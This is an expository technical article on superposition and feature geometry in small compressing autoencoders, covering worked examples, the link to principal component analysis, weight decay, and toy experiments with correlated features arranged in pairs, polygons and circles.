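# Superposition and Feature Geometry in Small Sparse Autoencoders

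## What superposition is, and what a small autoencoder does

In superposition, a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that can be present or absent, such as whether a passage contains the word December, or that can take a value, such as how far north a city lies. A layer with m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another, so a network that stores more than m features in it must let some of their directions overlap. Measuring one feature then also picks up a little of the features it overlaps with. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes from its internal activity, care about superposition because it would explain why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things.

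Superposition is hard to study in large language models because nobody has a list of the features they hold. Researchers therefore also train very small networks on features they choose. They usually use an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with a middle layer narrower than the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) established this approach using synthetic data. Researchers still don't know how far the arrangements of features in these small networks explain those found in large ones.

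### Features as directions

The state of a layer with m neurons is a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. Elhage and colleagues take the view that each feature has its own direction in that space, and that the layer's state is the sum of every feature's value times its direction. The best-known evidence for this comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

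Features are harder to define in a large model. Elhage and colleagues lean towards defining them as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admit that this is slightly circular. The problem doesn't arise in small models because the experimenter specifies the features.

Two mathematical facts make it plausible that a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. First, an n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Second, compressing a list of numbers into fewer dimensions generally loses information, but one can often recover the list if most of its entries are zero. Most features of text and images do seem to be absent from most inputs. If two independent features each appear in 1% of inputs, they appear together in only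 0.01%, so they rarely interfere with each other when both are present. A feature that is present can still create a false signal for one that is absent, but a network can filter out much of that signal.

### The compressing autoencoder

The network that Elhage and colleagues built has one matrix of weights, W, with m rows and d columns. Each column is the direction of one of the d features. The network first compresses its input x, the list of feature values, into m numbers by computing Wx. It then expands those numbers with the same matrix turned on its side, Wᵀ, adds a constant for each feature (the bias, b), and sets every negative result to zero. This last operation is the ReLU. Altogether:

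x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared difference between x′ and x. The weights are called "tied" because the same matrix is used to encode and decode, so each feature has a single direction for both writing it into the middle layer and reading it out. A version without the ReLU, x′ = WᵀWx + b, serves as the baseline.

These networks are tiny. Elhage and colleagues put 5 features into 2 dimensions, 20 into 5 and 400 into 30. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) used the same design on a larger scale in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, for 10,000 words of real text, with middle layers of, for example, 200 or 1,000 dimensions.

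Multiplying out the formula shows where each reconstructed value comes from. Write wᵢ for the direction of feature i and fᵢ for its value. The network returns

f′ᵢ = ReLU( |wᵢ|² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ )

The first term is the signal, which is the feature's own value times the squared length of its direction. The second is the interference, which is the sum of the contributions from every other feature that is present, and the last is the bias. The size of each contribution to the interference depends on the inner product wᵢ · wⱼ. For directions of length 1, this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite.

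These inner products form a d-by-d matrix, WᵀW, called the Gram matrix of the feature directions. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the directions, and its off-diagonal entries are the interference between them. W affects the output only through WᵀW, which stays the same when all the directions are rotated together, so researchers tend to plot the Gram matrix rather than W.

### Three features in two dimensions

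In this example, three features have directions of length 1 that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The inner product of any two different directions is −0.5. The biases are zero, and each feature has the value 1 when it is present.

| Features present | Before the ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
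| 1 | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

When a feature appears alone, the autoencoder reconstructs it perfectly, because the ReLU sets the negative values it causes in other outputs to zero. When two features appear together, each reduces the other by half, and three together cancel out completely.

How well this works depends on how often the features coincide. Suppose that each is present in 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others. Then two or more coincide in fewer than 1 percent of inputs, and the average squared error is about 0.004. The alternative is to give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always guess the average for feature 3, which produces an error of 0.0475, about twelve times as large. When each feature is present in half of all inputs, the triangle is worse, with an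 error of 0.56 against 0.25. The two arrangements have equal error when each feature is present in a third of inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw the same dependence in trained networks, which dropped the less important features when features were dense and began to overlap them as features became sparse. For three equally important and equally sparse features, they give the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement.

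The triangle needs no bias because all its interference is negative. Directions less than 90 degrees apart interfere positively, and a ReLU alone doesn't remove positive interference. Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 are now the words December, Christmas and July. Place December and Christmas 60 degrees apart, and point July directly away from the pair. A passage that contains only December now gives Christmas a false reading of 0.5. A bias of −0.5 on both words cancels the false reading but also lowers December's own reading from 1 to 0.5. In a passage with both words, each gets 1 from itself, 0.5 from the other and −0.5 from the bias, so the reconstruction is exact.

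So the better arrangement depends on which words occur together and how often. If July never appears in a passage with either of the other two, the narrow arrangement is better than the triangle when passages with both December and Christmas are more than half as common as passages with exactly one of them. Prieto and colleagues call interference that helps in this way constructive. The same example also involves interference filtering, in which a ReLU and a negative bias remove unwanted interference and so keep Christmas at zero in a passage that mentions only December.

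### The linear version and principal component analysis

Without the ReLU, the triangle loses its advantage. When only feature 1 is active, the network reconstructs (1, 0, 0) as (1, −0.5, −0.5), and no later step removes the two false values. With three independent features of equal variance, a linear network with two dimensions loses at least a third of the total variance whichever plane it uses, so overlapping the features is no better than dropping one. When the features are correlated, some planes preserve more variance than others, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the best one.

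PCA finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on (Jolliffe and Cadima, 2016, *Principal component analysis*). The first few directions give the best approximation of the data in that number of dimensions, measured by squared distance, and their share of the variance shows how good it is. In one of the paper's examples, nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth, two components account for over 95 percent of the variation because the measurements rise and fall together, and the first component amounts to overall size. PCA cannot compress independent features of equal variance in this way.

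### Weight decay and R-squared

Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero during training. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, describes it as a penalty on the squared size of the weights, added to the prediction error, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. When two solutions reconstruct the data equally well, weight decay favours the one with smaller weights, which in a compressing autoencoder means shorter feature directions.

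Weight decay is widely used, from image classifiers to large language models, but any effect it has on the geometry of a small autoencoder may not carry over to a language model. In *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?*, D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) discuss language models that see nearly all their training data only once. They argue that weight decay helps these models by lowering training loss and making training steadier, not by acting as an explicit penalty on complexity.

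R-squared measures how well a network recovers one feature. It is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error on that feature to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, always guessing the feature's average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0. R-squared can be fairly high even when the network outputs only half the correct value. For example, a feature that is 1 in the 10 percent of passages containing a certain word and 0 in the rest has a variance of 0.09. If a network returns 0.5 wherever the word occurs and 0 everywhere else, the average squared error is 0.025 and R-squared is about 0.72.

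Prieto and colleagues use this measure to define superposition. A set of features is in superposition if each one overlaps with at least one other and some decoder recovers all of them with an R-squared within a chosen margin of 1. They call it linear superposition when a linear decoder, with no ReLU, is enough to recover a feature.

### Two networks that share a name

The networks described so far are autoencoders for sparse data, but the term "sparse autoencoder" usually refers to a different kind of network. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) explains that a classic autoencoder for compression has a middle layer far smaller than its input and works much like PCA, whereas a sparse autoencoder's middle layer can be larger than its input, but only a few of its entries can be nonzero at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes sparse autoencoders as projecting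 into a much higher-dimensional space to separate features that a model holds in superposition.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained an early example in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Its inputs were activations from small language models, mainly lists of 512 or 1,024 numbers. In the main interpretability comparison, its middle layer was twice as wide as its input. A penalty on the sum of the middle layer's values kept most of them at zero.

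The formulas for the compressing network and the sparse autoencoder of Cunningham and colleagues are easy to confuse because both have tied weights and a ReLU. The sparse autoencoder applies its ReLU to the middle layer, while the compressing network applies one only at the output. Training forces the sparse autoencoder's middle layer to be sparse, whereas in the compressing network the input itself is sparse.

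From here on, "compressing autoencoder" means the small network that packs d features into m dimensions, and "sparse autoencoder", or SAE, means only the tool for taking a model's activations apart. A "feature" is a property of the input, and "latents" are the units in an SAE's middle layer. Peng and colleagues instead call the property a "concept" and use "feature" for a single number in a network's layer.

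### Polygons in small models, circles in large ones

When Elhage and colleagues trained compressing autoencoders on independent features, the feature directions formed opposed pairs, polygons and similar regular figures, which keep harmful overlap low. They suspected that this geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model. In language models, by contrast, researchers have found the months of the year arranged in order around a circle, and clusters of related concepts whose directions lie close together.

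One would not expect either pattern from a network that spreads its features apart to limit interference. If the twelve months are evenly spaced on a circle, with directions of length 1, neighbours are 30 degrees apart. A passage that mentions only January would then give February a reading of 0.87 before any bias, which makes the circle a poor way to store months if interference is only noise.

Prieto and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the data. Words in real text do not occur independently. In the encyclopedia text they used, January shares passages with February and December more often than with August. They argue that correlations like these, or like the one between December and Christmas, produce both the circles and the clusters when they occur across a whole vocabulary. They also show that circles can arise without such correlations in the data, in networks that have to calculate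 with angles, so finding a circle in a language model does not establish its cause.

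## Theory: when a small autoencoder acts like principal component analysis

The theory compares the compressing autoencoder with and without a ReLU at the output. The version without the ReLU is linear, and mathematicians solved it in the 1980s. The ReLU version has exact solutions only in special cases. One of these, with two features and one dimension, is small enough to work out by hand and shows when overlap helps and when it hurts.

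### The best linear autoencoder

The linear network returns WᵀWf + b. Write P for the Gram matrix WᵀW. Its rank, the number of independent directions in its output, is at most m, because everything the network returns has passed through m numbers. The best bias makes the network work on each feature's deviation from its average, so in the next few formulas f stands for those deviations. The average squared error is then

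L = tr( (I − P) S (I − P) )

I is the identity matrix, and tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. S is the covariance matrix of the features. Its diagonal entries are their variances, and its other entries are positive for pairs of features that tend to occur together and negative for pairs that tend to occur apart.

Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that this error has a unique minimum, at which the network projects the data onto the first m principal components. The point closest to f in any m-dimensional subspace is its perpendicular projection, so the best P is a projector, a matrix that leaves vectors inside the subspace unchanged and removes whatever is perpendicular to it. The error is then the total variance minus the variance inside the subspace, and the first m principal components span the subspace with the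 most variance. If λ₁, …, λ_d are the variances along the components, from largest to smallest, the remaining error is λₘ₊₁ + … + λ_d.

Their theorem covers networks with separate encoding and decoding matrices, but tied weights reach the same minimum when the rows of W are the m principal directions, each with length 1. In a separate paper, Baldi describes the error landscape as free of local minima. It does have many saddle points, where the slope is zero but the error is not at its lowest, and these could slow training. A linear autoencoder that trains for long enough should therefore end up doing PCA.

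### What correlations add to the error

Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and all have variance s. Then S is s times the identity matrix, and the error becomes

L = s [ Σᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ]

Elhage and colleagues use this formula, with a weight for each feature's importance, to explain why a linear network gains nothing from superposition. They call the first sum "feature benefit", because it shrinks as the directions approach length 1. The second is interference, which grows with any overlap, positive or negative. For the triangle, the error is 1.5s with directions of length 1. Shrinking them to a squared length of 2/3 reduces the error to s, the same as dropping one feature.

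Correlations change this. For each pair of features i and j with covariance Sᵢⱼ, the error gains the term

−2 Sᵢⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) [ (1 − |wᵢ|²) + (1 − |wⱼ|²) ]

If the two features tend to occur together and their directions point the same way, this term is negative and the error falls. The size of the drop depends on how far each direction's length is below 1. A feature with a full-length direction already reconstructs itself, so overlapping with other features doesn't reduce its error. Overlap between correlated features therefore helps only when the hidden layer has too few dimensions for all the features.

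With three or more features, the error includes a further term, 2 Sⱼₖ (wᵢ · wⱼ)(wᵢ · wₖ), for each correlated pair j and k and each third feature i. This term raises the error when j and k occur together and both change the reconstruction of i in the same direction. Because these contributions add up, a network can't give every correlated pair a large overlap. PCA finds the overlaps that balance all these terms.

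### Constructive interference

The balance is perfect when the rank of S is no greater than m. All the data then lie in an m-dimensional subspace, PCA loses nothing, and Pf = f. Written out for feature i, this is

fᵢ = Pᵢᵢ fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Pᵢⱼ fⱼ

The sum on the right is the interference. Moving the other term across gives the identity that Prieto and colleagues use to define the constructive case:

interference on feature i = (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ

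So the interference is proportional to the value being reconstructed. The feature's own direction supplies the fraction Pᵢᵢ of that value, and the other features supply the rest. If two features always have the same value and share one dimension, each supplies half of its own reconstruction and half of the other's. If the values of twelve features follow a cosine around a circle, each 30 degrees behind the last, their covariance has rank 2, so two dimensions represent all twelve exactly. Pᵢᵢ is then 1/6, and the other five sixths of each reconstructed value comes from interference.

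The trace of a projector equals its rank, so the average of Pᵢᵢ is m/d. As the bottleneck narrows, each feature depends more on the others.

The identity also explains why absent features stay at zero in this case. In terms of the original values rather than deviations from the average, the interference and the bias add up to (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ. This is 0 whenever fᵢ is 0, so the network doesn't need a ReLU to avoid false readings.

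Real data rarely fit exactly into m dimensions. If εᵢ is the part of feature i that the reconstruction misses, the interference is (1 − Pᵢᵢ) fᵢ − εᵢ, and the variances of the εᵢ add up to the variance outside the first m components. Prieto and colleagues argue that text is close enough to low rank for the useful first term to matter. The second term can still produce false readings for absent words, but interference filtering can remove these within the same network. They also caution that the network learns P from a finite sample, so the interference matches the signal less well in new passages that combine words in unusual ways.

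### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case with more features than dimensions has two features and one dimension. Each feature is present, with the value 1, in a fraction p of inputs, and both are present in a fraction q, so exactly one is present in a fraction 2(p − q). The table gives the average squared error for the three natural ways to arrange the weights when p = 0.1.

| Arrangement | w₁ and w₂ | Error | q = 0.01 | q = 0.05 |
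|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared direction | 0.71 and 0.71 | p − q | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Opposed pair with ReLU | 1 and −1 | 2q | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Dedicated dimension | 1 and 0 | p(1 − p) | 0.09 | 0.09 |

With a shared direction, the network correctly returns (1, 1) when both features are present. When only one is present, it returns (0.5, 0.5) regardless of which one it is, an error of 0.5. This happens in a fraction 2(p − q) of inputs, so the average error is p − q. An opposed pair, like the triangle, reconstructs either feature exactly when it occurs alone, but the two cancel when they occur together, giving an error of 2. A dedicated dimension reconstructs one feature perfectly, and the network outputs the average, p, for the other.

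At q = 0.01 the features are independent, since 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the opposed pair wins easily. At q = 0.05 it is the worst of the three. The shared direction overtakes it when p − q is less than 2q, that is, when q exceeds p/3. In words, the features should share a direction if more than a third of the inputs that contain one also contain the other. For p = 0.1 the crossover is at q = 0.033, a correlation of about 0.26. (A small positive bias improves the opposed pair slightly and moves the crossover to 0.034.)

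*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) works through this example with independent features. The opposed pair has a loss of 2p², and the dedicated dimension has a loss of p because the network has no bias with which to output the second feature's average. The opposed pair therefore has the lower loss whenever p is below 1/2. Adding a bias would lower this threshold to 1/3.

Rare features seldom interfere if they are independent, because q is then p² and the ratio q/p shrinks along with p. But the rule q > p/3 depends only on that ratio, and making correlated features sparser does not necessarily lower it. For example, if Christmas appears in half of the passages that mention December, it may continue to do so however rare both words are in the whole collection.

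The shared direction beats the dedicated dimension under a weaker condition, q > p², which holds for any positive correlation. It is also the first principal component of the two features. Elhage and colleagues noticed this solution in their networks and described it as a collapse, in which the network keeps the sum of two correlated features and discards their difference, losing the information about which one is present. Prieto and colleagues attribute the collapse to the data, in which every principal component carried substantial variance, so dropping any of them lost something important. When many features share a few strong components, they can overlap and remain distinct. For example, the twelve cosine features above share two components but occupy twelve different positions on a circle.

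### Many independent features

*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) analyses the ReLU network in the limit of very many independent, equally frequent features, the opposite extreme from two correlated ones. In that limit, each output receives its own signal plus a sum of many small contributions, which behaves like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. The error depends only on the size of that noise, not on the details of individual overlaps.

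Cowsik and colleagues derived a lower bound on the noise. If the diagonal of the matrix that maps inputs to outputs is scaled to 1, the variance of the interference is at least (d/m − 1) times the variance of a feature, or nine times at ten-to-one compression. The noise can still be small, because rare features have very small variances. If each feature is present in one input in a thousand, with a value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the minimum noise has a standard deviation of about 0.055, while a feature that is present has an average value of 0.5. A slightly negative bias removes most of this noise. For features this sparse, they found that the error per feature is roughly proportional to p²d/m, apart from a logarithmic factor, compared with about (1 − m/d)p/3 in the linear network. The advantage of the ReLU therefore grows as independent features become rarer.

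The arrangement that meets their bound has a matrix proportional to a projector, as the PCA solution does, but the two differ in two ways. First, PCA chooses the subspace from the covariance of the data, whereas independent, equally frequent features favor no direction and the network only needs to treat them all alike. Second, the ReLU network scales the projector up, by d/m before any further adjustment, so that it reconstructs each feature's own value at full strength. In the triangle, for example, vectors with a squared length of 2/3 are a solution for the linear network, while vectors of length 1 suit the ReLU network.

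Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give a more general account of such shapes in *Spectral Superposition*. They study the matrix WWᵀ, which has only m rows and columns and doesn't change when one relabels the features. They also use a measure from Elhage and colleagues of the fraction of a dimension each feature takes up, which is |wᵢ|⁴ divided by the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all features j, including i itself. Ivanov and colleagues proved that if these fractions add up to m, their maximum, the features divide into groups that occupy perpendicular subspaces. The directions in each group are then spread evenly, meaning that their squared projections onto any line in the subspace add up to the same total. That total is 3/2 for a triangle and 2 for an opposed pair. In 3,200 trained networks with 1,024 independent features, the fractions did add up to nearly m, with small shortfalls when features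 were very sparse. The fractions also add up to m in the PCA solution, but the total there is 1 in every direction, so one can distinguish PCA from filtering by this total but not by the sum of the fractions alone.

### How weight decay favours overlap

Weight decay favours the PCA solution because its weights have a smaller squared norm. The sum of the squared weights, which an L2 penalty penalizes, equals the trace of WᵀW. When WᵀW is a projector of rank m, as in the PCA solution, the trace is m. A network that filters interference needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature it stores, so its total is about d if it stores all d features. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the PCA solution has a squared weight norm of 200, while complete filtering would need about 10,000. Prieto and colleagues conclude that weight decay and a tight bottleneck together lead even a ReLU network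 towards solutions that exploit correlations. Negative biases widen the gap, because the network has to lengthen its directions to make up for what the bias subtracts. In one network trained by Cowsik and colleagues, the biases were about −0.18 and the diagonal entries about 1.29.

For the linear network one can calculate the effect of the penalty exactly. Add c times the sum of squared weights to the error. The problem then separates into one small problem for each principal component. If a component has variance s and the network passes on a fraction g of it, the cost is

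s(1 − g)² + cg

Setting the derivative to zero gives g = 1 − c/(2s). When s is below c/2, this value is negative, so the best choice is g = 0, which drops the component. The penalty therefore shrinks every component, weak ones most, and can leave the network using fewer than m dimensions.

The formula also holds when the weights are not tied. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) showed in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that when a separate encoder and decoder each have an L2 penalty, the two matrices are transposes of each other wherever the slope of the penalized error is zero. A penalty of c/2 on each matrix therefore adds up to the same total, cg, for each component and shrinks it by the same amount.

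Because of the cut-off at c/2, whether the network stores a rare feature depends on which other features appear with it. Suppose ten words each appear in one passage in a thousand, and c is 0.004. A word that appears independently of the others has a variance of about 0.001, which is below the cut-off of 0.002, so giving it a dimension would reduce the error too little to justify the weights. If the ten words always appear together, their shared component has a variance of about 0.01, and the network passes on 80 percent of it. The network can therefore store words as a group when they are too rare to store separately, but they become hard to tell apart.

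In the example with two features and one dimension, the squared weight norm is 1 for the shared direction and 2 for the opposed pair. If the weights keep their lengths, the losses become p − q + c and 2q + 2c, respectively, and the crossover moves from q = p/3 to q = (p − c)/3. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.03, it falls from 0.033 to 0.023. A pair of features with q = 0.03 would then switch from opposed directions to a shared one, with a loss of 0.10 instead of 0.12. In fact, the penalty shortens the weights somewhat in both arrangements. If we account for this and keep the biases at zero, the crossover is at about 0.025.

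These formulas describe a penalty that is part of the error. Many researchers instead train with AdamW, an optimizer that shrinks the weights directly at each step. AdamW builds on Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient according to the size of its recent gradients. A penalty inside the error would be rescaled in the same way, but AdamW's decay is not. Both methods should make the weights smaller, but an AdamW decay setting can't be used as c in the formula. Prieto and colleagues report using AdamW for two of their additional models, a network that adds numbers and a small transformer.

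### Linear and non-linear superposition

The definitions of superposition that Prieto and colleagues use allow any decoder, meaning any function that takes the m numbers Wf and returns estimates of all d features. Write R²ᵢ for its R-squared on feature i. Formally, a set of features F is in superposition, with tolerance ε, if it meets two conditions:

- for every feature i in F there is another feature j in F with wᵢ · wⱼ ≠ 0
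- some decoder reaches R²ᵢ ≥ 1 − ε for every i in F

A feature in such a set is in linear superposition if a linear decoder also reaches 1 − ε for it. It is in non-linear superposition if only non-linear decoders reach that score. The decoder need not be the network's own, so a feature in a ReLU autoencoder can be in linear superposition. One tests for this by training a separate linear decoder on the middle layer.

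The two-feature example contains both linear and non-linear superposition. With independent features and p = 0.1, the opposed pair with a ReLU scores 0.89 on each feature. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* shows that no linear decoder can score above 0.5 with this arrangement, for any p, so the features are in non-linear superposition at a tolerance of 0.2. With q = 0.05 and a shared direction, a linear decoder scores 0.72 and a ReLU can't improve on it. These features are in linear superposition at a tolerance of 0.3, but they aren't in superposition at 0.2, because no decoder recovers them well enough. The classification can therefore depend heavily on ε.

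For uncorrelated features, the R-squared scores that a linear decoder can reach add up to at most m, the number of dimensions. With 200 dimensions and a tolerance of 0.1, no more than 222 uncorrelated features can pass the linear test. If a network holds thousands of features in 200 dimensions and most of them pass, it must be using correlations in the data.

The same inference fails for small groups of features, because the definition doesn't require F to have more members than there are dimensions. If a network stores two features 60 degrees apart in two dimensions and ignores a third feature, a linear decoder can undo the overlap exactly. The two stored features therefore count as being in linear superposition, even if they are independent. Twelve words in a layer of 1,000 dimensions could also pass the test just because the layer has enough dimensions to separate them. A high score for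 such a group shows that a linear decoder is sufficient, but not that correlations are the reason.

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this superposition. Elhage and colleagues present the linear network as a baseline without superposition because it essentially performs PCA. Yet their formal criterion for superposition is that WᵀW is not invertible, which is true of any autoencoder that compresses d features into m < d dimensions, since WᵀW is then a d-by-d matrix of rank at most m. Their claim makes sense if we count only the features the network represents. When features are independent and differ in importance, the linear network represents the m most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, so nothing overlaps. When features are correlated, however, PCA can partly represent every feature using the same few dimensions.

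*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) defines superposition most broadly, as any linear projection to fewer dimensions. PCA qualifies, although the paper's theory assumes uncorrelated features of equal variance, the only case in which PCA has no structure to exploit. Prieto and colleagues say that PCA "can be viewed as a form of superposition" when correlated features reinforce one another, but they also require the features to be recoverable, which narrows the claim. For d independent features of equal variance in m dimensions, PCA gives an average R-squared of m/d. With 10,000 features in 200 dimensions, that is 0.02, far too low to count as recovery under any sensible tolerance.

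A forum post, *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, takes nearly the opposite position on circles. According to the post, the hypothesis treats a layer as a sparse combination of vectors with no important structure beyond correlations, and the days of the week lying on a circle in the right order is additional structure. Constructive interference could explain this order, but only if the data cont ​ains the relevant cyclic correlations.

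Terminology affects how one decomposes a network. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental interference, in which unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from structural interference, in which features share dimensions because they are related. They regard incidental interference as something to undo, and structural interference as information that a list of separate features would lose.

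### What is unproved for ReLU networks

There is no equivalent of Baldi and Hornik's theorem for the ReLU network. Nobody can yet use the statistics of a set of correlated features, the latent size and the penalty to calculate, in general, which arrangement has the lowest error. Prieto and colleagues say they lack a complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

One difficulty in analysing a ReLU network is that the covariance matrix does not determine its error. For example, three features can each be present in half of all inputs, with every pair independent, in more than one way. In one dataset, either none or exactly two of the features are present, with all four combinations equally likely. In another, either exactly one or all three are present, again with all four combinations equally likely. Both datasets have the same covariance matrix, and the best linear network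 in two dimensions has an error of 0.25 on both. The triangle with a ReLU and no bias has an error of 0.375 on the first dataset and 0.75 on the second, where inputs with all three features cancel completely. A theory of the ReLU network therefore has to account for how features occur together in larger groups, not only in pairs.

Linear and ReLU networks also train differently. The linear network has no local minima to get stuck in, but Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent had trouble moving their ReLU networks from one geometry to another and often ended at an inferior solution, so they trained several copies and kept the best. Even a full description of the best arrangement would not be enough to predict which one a given network learns.

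Each existing result relies on an assumption that excludes the case of interest. Cowsik and colleagues solve the problem for independent features, assuming a statistical symmetry that they observed in trained networks but did not derive. They name correlated data as an open question. Ivanov and colleagues' theorem requires the network to use all its capacity, a condition they confirmed only in small models. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) analyses the same tied network on sparse inputs but replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube. An opposed pair of features works because the ReLU sets negative values to zero, and an odd power leaves them negative.

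The weight-norm argument has a similar limit because it compares only two extremes, a pure projector and a network that stores every feature at full length. A trained network can fall between them, storing common words in nearly separate directions and rarer ones in shared directions, and leaving others out. The totals m and d don't determine where between the extremes it will fall.

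## Experiments on invented data: pairs, polygons and circles

Researchers train ReLU networks on data whose statistics they set, then inspect the Gram matrix to see which arrangements of features the networks learn. Elhage and colleagues started with independent features in 2022, then used features linked in pairs. Prieto and colleagues later used twelve features correlated in a ring, like the months of the year.

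### Polygons from independent features

Elhage and colleagues generated data in which each feature is 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance, which multiplies its squared error.

"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with an experiment in which a network has two dimensions to represent five features of decreasing importance. When the features were dense, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension, much as PCA would. At 80 percent sparsity, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and left out the fifth. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon.

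Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature with the value 1 gives each neighbour a false reading of 0.31. Opposed pairs produce no such positive interference. The networks that formed pentagons learned slightly negative biases to cancel the false readings, and as a result their feature vectors were somewhat longer than 1.

In larger networks, the features formed many copies of the same few shapes. With 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the fraction of a dimension that each feature took up clustered around a few values. It was 3/4 for features in a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 in a triangle, 1/2 in an opposed pair and 2/5 in a pentagon. A few features had a value of 3/8, which corresponds to a square antiprism, a cube with one face twisted. Each shape occupied its own perpendicular subspace, so features interfered only with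 others in the same shape. Opposed pairs predominated over a wide range of sparsities.

The regular shapes depend on the features being alike. Five equally important features, each present in 5 percent of inputs, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changed abruptly to two opposed pairs, with the rare feature left out. The two arrangements have equal error at that point, so a small change in frequency can switch the best arrangement from one to the other.

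### Correlated pairs and their collapse

Elhage and colleagues created correlated features by making all members of a set present or absent together, though each member's value varied independently when present. In their anticorrelated sets, only one member could be present at a time.

When two pairs of features shared two dimensions, the networks placed partners at right angles if they were correlated and in opposite directions if they were anticorrelated. A larger network, with ten dimensions for two sets of ten correlated features, made the features within each set nearly perpendicular, so almost all the overlap was between the sets. This is consistent with the formula for the linear network, in which overlap doesn't help features whose directions already have full length.

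Three correlated pairs in two dimensions cannot all be perpendicular. In this case, the arrangement the networks learned depended on how often the features were present.

| Share of inputs containing a given feature (approximate) | Arrangement of the six features |
|---|---|
| Up to 5% | Hexagon, with partners side by side |
| 5–15% | One pair merged into a single direction |
| 15–20% | Two pairs merged |
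| 25–50% | All three pairs merged |
| 50% and above | Closest to PCA |

Elhage and colleagues point out that six independent features do not form a hexagon. In a hexagon, each feature has a neighbour 60 degrees away on either side, and each neighbour adds half its value to the feature's reading. When the features are independent, both contributions are usually false readings. But if one neighbour is a correlated partner, it is never active while the feature is absent, so only the other neighbour causes false readings.

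When the network merges a pair, it keeps the sum of the two features and loses the difference. The way the data is generated determines how large this loss is. If each feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, the sum has 7 − 6p times the variance of the difference, which is 6.7 times at p = 0.05 and 4 times at p = 0.5. The two features in a pair are therefore less strongly correlated in the dense data, where the network merges them, than in the sparse data, where it keeps them separate.

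A likely cause of the collapse as the features get denser is that several pairs are then present at once, and the ReLU can no longer filter out the interference between them. Stronger correlation can't be the cause. Elhage and colleagues describe PCA and superposition as strategies that trade off: correlation favours PCA, sparsity favours superposition, and features that are both sparse and correlated lead to mixtures.

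A network can also pass through a PCA-like stage before it reaches its final geometry. When trained on two sets of three correlated features in three dimensions, a network first learned a linear PCA solution, then rearranged the features in distinct steps to form an octahedron. The octahedron's three pairs of opposite features lie at right angles to one another, and each pair contains one feature from each set. Elhage and colleagues saw a few other routes to similar endpoints. If the PCA-like stage is common, a network stopped early may show overlaps between correlated features that further training would have removed.

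### Why pairs do not make an ordered circle

The hexagon places partners side by side, a little like neighbouring months on a circle, but the data do not determine the order around it. Swapping two partners or exchanging one pair for another leaves the statistics unchanged, so eight orders are equally good, even when rotations and reflections are counted as the same order. A circle of months has only one correct order.

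Prieto and colleagues trace the difference to the principal components. Three correlated pairs have three equally strong components, one for each pair, and two dimensions can hold only two of them. The two features in a pair also have equal weights on all three components, so PCA places them at the same point. PCA produces an ordered circle only if two components are stronger than the rest and each feature has its own combination of weights on those two. Correlations that fade gradually with distance around a ring meet both conditions.

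### Twelve features in a ring

Prieto and colleagues generated data of this kind with twelve features that stand for the months. For each sample, their program picks a month, converts it to an angle θ on a circle and adds a little random noise. It then computes a score for each feature k from 0 to 11:

ℓₖ = β cos(θ − 2πk/12) + b

Features near the chosen angle get the highest scores. The program converts each score ℓₖ to a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−ℓₖ)), and switches the feature on with that probability, independently of the other features. The constant β sets how strongly the probability depends on the angle, and b, which is negative, makes all the features rarer.

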